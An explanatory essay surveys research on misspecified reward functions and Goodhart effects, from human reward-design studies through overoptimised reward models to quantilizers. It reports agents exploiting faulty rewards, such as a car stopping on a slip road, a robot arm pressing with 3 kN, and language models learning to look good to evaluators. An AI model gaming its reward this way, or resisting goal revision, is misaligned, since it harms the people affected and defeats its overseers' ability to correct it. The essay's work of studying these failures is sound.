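In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people write reward functions for a task so small that four numbers are enough to specify a correct one. The participants came from four American research universities. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function and a learning algorithm, and could train agents to see how they behaved.

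The agent lives on a small square grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The stated aim was for it to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants could assign rewards to only four states. The stated aim translates directly into a correct reward function, but one participant wrote a quite different one.

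| State of the agent | Score that matches the stated aim | One participant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

The best plan under the participant's reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each score seems reasonable on its own. Being both hungry and thirsty is worst, being neither is best, and quenching thirst is a step towards eating.

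The total reward over many steps explains why. On the smaller, 16-square version of the grid, food and water can be nine steps apart. An agent that leaves the water has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty again. If it becomes thirsty while hungry, it loses a point for every step until it drinks. If it stays by the water, it is hungry but seldom thirsty, so it collects 0.3 points on most steps.

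Booth and colleagues tested the submitted functions with a method that calculates a nearly optimal plan, so a poor learner could not cause a failure. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions produced the right behaviour. Only 47% also did so when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 53%, or 16 of the 30, did not express the intended task.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a habit of rating each state by how good it seems. Most participants (83%) talked about the task this way, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up its rewards over time. One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still chose a function that gave 0.5 points for that state. The function failed in the hard layout, though it worked in the easy one.

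These failures seriously undermine the hope that short goals are easy to get right. The complexity of human values did not cause them, since the participants knew exactly what they were supposed to achieve. However, the participants were writing functions under time pressure, not reviewing finished ones, and some were undergraduates. They were also trying to help the agent learn, and 97% changed the simple reward for that purpose even though every available algorithm could have learned from it.

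### Why watching the agent is not enough

Most designers test a reward function as well as reading it. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, which usually means training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. This can expose faults that nobody saw in the text, but it can also mislead, because the agent's behaviour depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

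Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four-number function and ranked the versions by how well the agents did. They then changed how heavily the algorithm discounted later rewards and ranked the versions again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Rankings from different algorithms, compared on 107 functions, had correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

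Participants sometimes abandoned good functions as a result. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who tried several functions and ended with one that was correct in at least the easy layout. Fifteen of them had rejected an earlier function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. A planner that searches reliably under the written goal would avoid much of this confusion.

### Choosing the better of two functions

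Recognising a good reward function is a different skill from writing one. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested recognition on the same food-and-water task. They showed 11 practitioners video clips of 12 trajectories, ranked from best to worst, and asked them to imagine that a domain expert had supplied the ranking. The participants then repeatedly chose which of two written reward functions better matched the expert's preferences.

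With only the functions and the ranked clips, the 11 experts picked the better function 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Six did no better than chance. Three made no mistakes, so the text contained enough information for some readers, but even one of these three complained that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

Muslimani and colleagues then gave the participants a score for each function, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. To calculate it, a computer adds up the rewards for each trajectory and compares the resulting ranking with the person's ranking, pair by pair. If there are no ties,

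coefficient = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car whose reward function gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. The three outcomes and the risky drive make six pairs. The function's ranking matches most people's on five pairs and differs on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

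Participants chose the better function 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient, and 95% of the time when they also had a chart of the two rankings. They also reported less mental effort. The chart showed which trajectories a function ranked wrongly, which is more useful for repairing a goal than a single number.

The study is small, and it was somewhat hard on unaided readers because Muslimani and colleagues chose functions that differed in scale or rated states by their immediate appeal. Participants also had to predict learning as well as judge the goal, since "better" meant that agents trained on the function performed better. The improvement still makes sense, because computing the coefficient includes the addition that most participants in the earlier experiment had neglected.

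### Tuning a lunar lander

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners to set the weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. Its reward function has eight terms, and good weights for them differ greatly in size.

One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and picked the better landing attempt in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Eleven new participants saw 15 of the pairs and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. All eleven could see the total reward their weights gave each attempt, and six also saw the coefficient.

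Agents trained on the final functions landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designers had the coefficient and 20% of the time when they didn't. Designers with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, but they still made an average of 44 adjustments each, compared with 50 in the other group. Each group had only five or six people, so one or two unusually good designers could change these averages a lot, and the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

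The control group had enough information to check each of the 15 pairs by hand, so the benefit seems to come from combining the comparisons into one score that changed with every adjustment. If so, part of the difficulty of checking a written goal is bookkeeping, which a computer can do.

But the study tested only the weights. Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight given terms were enough to describe a good landing, so no participant had to notice a missing one. The coefficient can reveal a missing term only if the ranked trajectories differ in what that term would measure. If every clip showed a landing on empty ground, no choice of weights would reveal that the function ignored people standing on the pad.

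### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now write these functions for people. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares methods in which a language model writes the reward as a short program, a learning algorithm trains a simulated robot on it, and the model revises the program after receiving feedback. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards, usually eight per round for five rounds.

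People had also written a reference reward for each task, which the language model could not read. The researchers used separate measures of success, and two researchers rated 257 video clips on whether the robot had completed its task and, in most cases, whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

In one task, a robot arm had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A trained policy earned at least 75% of the available reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The same benchmark has another reward that represents human preferences, and the policy scored poorly on it.

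The benchmark's reference rewards already include terms for contact force, so someone looking only for missing terms might have overlooked the fault. To find it, a reader would have to work out how the score changes as the force rises, much as Knox and colleagues worked out how many crashes a penalty allowed.

Walking showed a similar problem. The reference reward multiplies scores for standing upright, moving at about 1 metre per second and using little effort, but it has no score for how the legs move. Across the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple policies by hand that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well, so the fault was in the reference rewards and not just in the training.

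The ratings are weak evidence of what people in general would think, because both raters co-wrote the study. They agreed fairly well on whether a robot had finished its task (correlation 0.83) but less on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). The force on the patient's arm does not depend on their opinion, though, and few people would consider backward hopping a normal way to walk.

The raters watched clips and did not review the programs, so the study cannot show whether careful readers would have caught these faults. Judging from video was itself unreliable on the tasks that involved helping a patient, where the raters' judgements of completion had a correlation of only 0.36 with the measured result. They tended to be too generous because the robot reached the patient and held a plausible pose, while the video often did not show whether the tool was touching the right place. On video,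 a force of 3 kN may look much like a gentle touch, but it is obvious in the simulator's numbers.

### Outcomes that nobody compares

All these checks depend on someone choosing which outcomes to compare. In some of its early searches, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* automatically checked, before training, that each new reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random movements. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, and the researchers eventually dropped it. Expert behavior is easy to tell from random movement, so passing the check was almost no evidence that a reward was good.

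A reward function can also have a high Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and still contain a serious fault, because the coefficient counts every pair equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs. If a function ranks 65 of them correctly but puts a crash above staying parked in the other, the coefficient is still 0.97. An optimiser searches for the highest score, so a single error at the top of the ranking can matter more than many errors lower down. Designers could give important pairs more weight, but they would first have to know which pairs were important.

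Knox and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to write a better reward themselves. They considered giving a car points for the share of its route that it completes. Under that rule, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. They could see the fault once they thought of the two taxis, but they did not get that comparison from the rule.

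A function that passes the crash test can still fail a comparison that the test leaves out. Suppose the designer of the invented 10 km trip adopts the penalty of 999,995, and the car can choose between two speeds. At 50 km/h it crashes once every million kilometres, and at 5 km/h once every ten million. A crash scores about a million points less than a successful trip, so the expected scores are about 20 − 10 = 10 at the higher speed and 20 − 1 = 19 at the lower one. The car would therefore choose 5 km/h and take two hours over a trip that could take 12 minutes.

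Penalizing the car more than 5 points for each hour on the road would reverse that choice. Tools such as He and Dragan's assisted design method can help designers find cases like this, but a person still has to notice that passengers don't want a safe trip at walking pace.

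## How much harm a missing term does when a goal is pursued hard

Leaving passengers' time out of a car's utility function makes a 10 km trip 108 minutes longer, which is a nuisance but not a disaster. Whether a nearly right goal gives nearly as good results as the right one depends on what happens to the things it omits as the machine gets better at pursuing it.

Russell wrote in 2014 that if a system controls several variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replies that the claim about extreme values is not obviously true. Extreme values are likely when maximising pushes the variables in the goal to values that would never arise naturally.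 A machine that only has to bring the variables in its goal to ordinary values may have less need to disturb everything else.

### Ten units of water

A town splits ten units of water between farms, which get x, and homes, which get y. The intended value is V = ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit given to either use adds less value than the one before, and V falls without limit as either share approaches zero. Only the farms have meters, so the written goal is U = x.

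| Farms (x, which is also U) | Homes (y) | V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Moving a little water from homes to farms changes V at a rate of 1/x − 1/y per unit. The rate is positive while the farms have less water than the homes, so the machine starts by helping the town.

An engineer who tested the machine between x = 2 and x = 5 would see both U and V rise at every step. V does not drop below its level at x = 2 until x passes 8. But moving x from 9.9 to 9.99 raises U by less than 1% and lowers V more than twice as much as the whole move from (5, 5) to (9, 1).

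If the town had started at (7, 3), the first test would have shown V falling. Early tests look successful only when the omitted thing is plentiful at the start, which is probably also when people are most likely to forget it.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that the same thing happens with a wide class of goals. They assume the following:

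- People care about several attributes of the world, and V is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- U is continuous and rises with each attribute it mentions, but it omits at least one.
- Resources are limited. A continuous function C measures how much each state of the world uses, C rises whenever any attribute rises, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible.
- The machine improves U gradually and eventually gets as close as anyone likes to the highest possible U.

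Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that U includes. They note that this need not be bad, since the minimum might be tolerable.

Under the main theorem's conditions, pursuing any incomplete U eventually brings V down to a given level v or lower, however low v is. The theorem requires that, for every v, the possible states in which V is at least v form a compact set, which means roughly that changing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or worse than v. It also requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

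The proof uses the fact that the set of states worth at least v is compact, which means that some state in it has the highest U. Lowering an omitted attribute from that state frees resources that can raise a mentioned one, so some possible state has a higher U than any state in the set. That state must therefore be outside the set and worth less than v. A machine that keeps raising U will also end up outside the set, whatever search method it uses.

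The example of the town's water fits the theorem exactly if each attribute is the logarithm of an amount of water. V is then a plain sum, and either attribute can fall without limit.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorem assumes that the machine can convert omitted attributes into something that U counts. If the homes drew their water from a separate well that the machine could not pipe to the farms, the machine could not increase U by reducing their supply.

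It also needs the omitted attribute to have a low enough floor. If the law guarantees the homes one unit, the machine stops at (9, 1), where V has fallen from 2.77 to 2.20 but nobody is dying of thirst.

The shape of V matters as well. If V were x + y, every split of the ten units would be worth 10 and the omission would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the relevant property with a ratio they call sensitivity:

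sensitivity of an attribute = gain in V from a little more of it ÷ resources that the increase uses

When V and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, the theorem holds if sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as an attribute grows, and every increase uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit. Water, food and health plausibly behave like this. People who believe that value is fragile think many less obvious things do too.

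In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, the harm is milder than in their theorem. A platform that recommends content cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and U counts only revenue and engagement. From an invented start of (1, 1, 7, 7), where V is 16, maximising U leads to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where V is 14.1. That is only moderately worse than the start, though the best possible V is 20, at (5, 5, 5, 5). The loss stops there because the constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

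### Freezing and revising

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in U also raises V. If the town uses only eight of its ten units, two for farms and six for homes, the machine can give the spare two to the farms, and V rises from 2.48 to 3.18. They accept that this would be hard to implement, because the designers would have to tell the machine to leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

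Another remedy is to revise the goal at regular intervals. This fails in the worst case if the machine may waste resources, because it could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in U, and people would have to switch it off at once. But if the machine wastes nothing, people can safely build U from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. V then rises with U for a while before people need to choose again. In the town, they would reward farm water while the farms were short of it and stop at (5, 5).

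This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere when they change its goal. Combining both remedies works better still. If V and C also have suitable curvature, a goal that trades the most sensitive attributes against the least sensitive ones leads to the best possible state, provided everything else is frozen.

To revise the goal, someone has to know how much a little more of each attribute would be worth, including the attributes the current goal omits, so in the town example someone has to check the taps.

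### Larger networks and stopped cars

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for such losses in trained agents. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and scored each on both the true and faulty rewards.

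In one traffic task, the true goal was mainly a short average journey time, but the written reward was for a high average speed. Small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed by letting motorway traffic move faster but left the passengers in the stopped car stuck.

In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as networks grew. In four of those, it fell suddenly at a certain size, as the network switched to a different kind of behaviour. An engineer who extended the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted the drop.

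The type of fault seems to have mattered. When the written reward included the right terms but gave one the wrong weight, larger networks did worse in one case out of four. When it measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered only part of the road network, they did worse in four out of five. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference fits the theorem, in which even an underweighted term stops the machine from driving its attribute to the minimum.

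Larger networks did no harm with two misspecified rewards in Riverraid, but longer training did harm with one of them. The first reward gave a plane points for staying alive and took points away for shooting, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and earned more of both rewards. The second gave too little weight to smooth movement. As training went on, the true reward at first rose along with the misspecified one, but eventually it fell.

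Some of the harm is debatable. When the COVID reward left out political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because the public might not accept strict rules before seeing signs of an outbreak. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall. A patient who can afford the insulin might prefer the larger network.

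The written and true rewards were positively correlated in nearly every case, even where pursuing the written one lowered the true one, so a quick statistical check would have missed most of these problems. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector in their main results scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

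### How a good proxy turns bad

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how pursuing a positively correlated proxy can do harm. A system can produce three outputs. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score unrelated to quality.

| Output | How often the system produces it | True quality | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
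| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the system's ordinary outputs, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88, but the output with the highest proxy score is the worst of the three. If the system draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the averages are as follows.

| Number of draws | Average proxy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
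| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A few draws help because they usually replace the second output with the first. Hundreds of draws almost guarantee that the rare third output appears and is selected.

Researchers have measured the same rise and fall in language models. Companies often train these with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimised language models to score highly on those. As the language models moved away from their original versions, their scores from the fixed reward model first rose and then fell.

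Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far it is worth going. They measure the distance K between the new and original models with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is large when the new model often gives responses that the original would rarely give. In their model, where the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with spread σ, the gain over the original model can never exceed

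σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may do harm. The limit set by the data grows slowly, rising by only 38% when the number of relevant comparisons increases from 1,000 to a million.

In the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes, a law of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. This strengthens the case that a proxy supports only a limited amount of optimisation. It doesn't show how much a hand-written goal supports, because nobody fits such goals to a known set of comparisons.

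Imperfect proxies do not all follow the same curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every output, which is harmless. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover, depending on conditions.

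Failures in language models can also be less dramatic than a stopped car. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that performance rarely collapses altogether and that a model more often learns to look good to its evaluators. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an automatic prompt change that raised a model's score for giving the expected reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording, and its precision in identifying defects had not improved.

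### Why rare errors matter most

The written goal can be split into the intended value and an error:

U = V + X

A plan can get a high U by being good (high V) or by being overrated (high X). Which of these a search finds depends on how common very good plans are compared with very overrated ones.

Suppose V follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors follow an identical, independent bell curve. On average, a plan's V is then about half its score. The best-scoring plan's score overstates its V, but searching more plans still leads to a better choice. The expected V of the best-scoring plan is 1.1 out of ten plans, 2.3 out of a thousand and 3.4 out of a million.

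Now suppose large errors are more common: one plan in 100 has an error above 10, one in 10,000 above 100, and one in a million above 1,000. Among ten plans, the largest error is usually about 4, so quality still has some effect on which plan wins. Among a million, the winner's error is probably above 1,000 and may be hundreds of points larger than the next largest. Almost every plan has a V between −5 and 5, so V has almost no effect on the choice, and the winning plan is about as good as one picked at random.

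Statisticians call the second kind of distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme values become rare only slowly. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results. If errors are independent of V and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, enough optimisation can raise V to any level. If errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an enormous U with no more V than it had at the start, even while staying very close to its original behaviour. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

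"Catastrophic" here means only that optimising achieves nothing. For optimisation to do harm, the overrated plans must also tend to be bad. In the town, U overrates a split most when the homes have almost no water, so a search for the highest U leads to the lowest V. The driving rewards that scored a crash above staying parked had the same kind of error.

This connection between error and value can matter more than the size of the tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that bell-curve errors only slowly weaken the link between a measure and the goal, while power-law errors like those in the second example can make higher scores on the measure go with worse results on the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimisation becoming useless, then harmful and sometimes catastrophic, as the tails of the errors grow heavier relative to those of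 the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal and found an exception to this order. In their example, large errors go with low values of the goal, and the expected value under strong optimisation is approximately

(η ÷ m)^(b − 1)

where m is the score that plans must exceed, η is the smallest possible error, and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, the expected value is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.001 if b is 4, so the lighter tail is worse. One constructed example doesn't overturn the general pattern, but it does mean that nobody can call a goal safe just because its errors have light tails.

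Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen true reward fall in such models. Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors there were not independent of quality, but they allow that a stronger search might find heavier tails.

Designers who write a goal by hand could cap its terms so that no single error can be enormous, but caps suit some goals better than others. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a machine that trades shares. Its true profits and losses are heavy-tailed, so capping its reward would remove its incentive to take account of the largest losses.

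### Stopping before the top

If most of the harm comes from the last stretch of optimisation, designers could build machines that stop before then. On this view, a nearly right goal is good enough for a machine of limited power. The town, for example, would welcome a machine that stopped at x = 5.

Marklund and colleagues support the view about limited power but are pessimistic about unlimited power. They compare an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent one that pursues a randomly chosen goal and changes the world beyond recognition, which they assume is far worse. Under their conditions, a highly capable machine with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the goal contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A page of 3,000 ordinary characters can hold at most 24,000 bits of that information, however well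 it is written. But with the right limit on the machine's capabilities, the same goal produces valuable results.

The assumption that maximising a random goal leaves almost nothing of value is close to the fragility thesis, so someone who rejects that thesis has reason to doubt this result. The practical difficulty is finding the right limit, because nobody could work out from U = x that the town should stop at 5.

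Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit optimisation without knowing V. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with a machine that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, called a quantilizer, chooses at random among the better plans instead of taking the best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition, which comes to three steps:

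1. The designers choose a base distribution, a way of drawing plans at random that they consider fairly safe, such as imitating human traders.
2. The machine ranks those plans by expected U.
3. It draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities.

With q at 1%, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times what the human traders would cause, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, explains another of Taylor's results, that quantilizing achieves the highest expected U of all methods that keep to such a limit.

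The earlier planner shows how much harm this does. It has a million equally likely plans, and U ranks ten terrible ones above all the others. Suppose the quality of the other plans follows a bell curve with a spread of 1, and U ranks them correctly.

| Share of plans the machine draws from | Average quality if the plan is not terrible | Chance of a terrible plan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.001% |
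| Top 10% | 1.8 | 0.01% |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 0.1% |
| Top 0.01% | 4.0 | 10% |
| Best plan only | – | 100% |

The best harmless plan would have a quality of about 4.9, so drawing from the top 1% gives up nearly half the quality possible with a perfect goal. *Explained simply quantilizers*, another post on LessWrong, describes the choice of percentage as a matter of how much risk people will accept. Repeated use adds to the risk, and a machine that draws from the top 1% a thousand times has a 63% chance of picking at least one terrible plan.

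*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to a robot whose reward is wrong in a few places, such as a shower with inflated readings. The robot looks for many ways to get a high reward, then picks one at random. It does well if the shower is one of many high-scoring places.

The town water example lacks this feature, because every high-scoring plan takes water from the homes. If the base distribution makes all splits equally likely and the machine draws from the top tenth, x lies between 9 and 10, and V averages 1.25. That is far better than the maximiser's result but well below the 2.77 the town had before it switched the machine on.

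A quantilizer is also weakest at finding plans that no person would, which is what people most want from a very capable machine. If human researchers would hit on a particular cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that imitates them needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably. The guarantee would then allow up to a billion times the harm the researchers would do.
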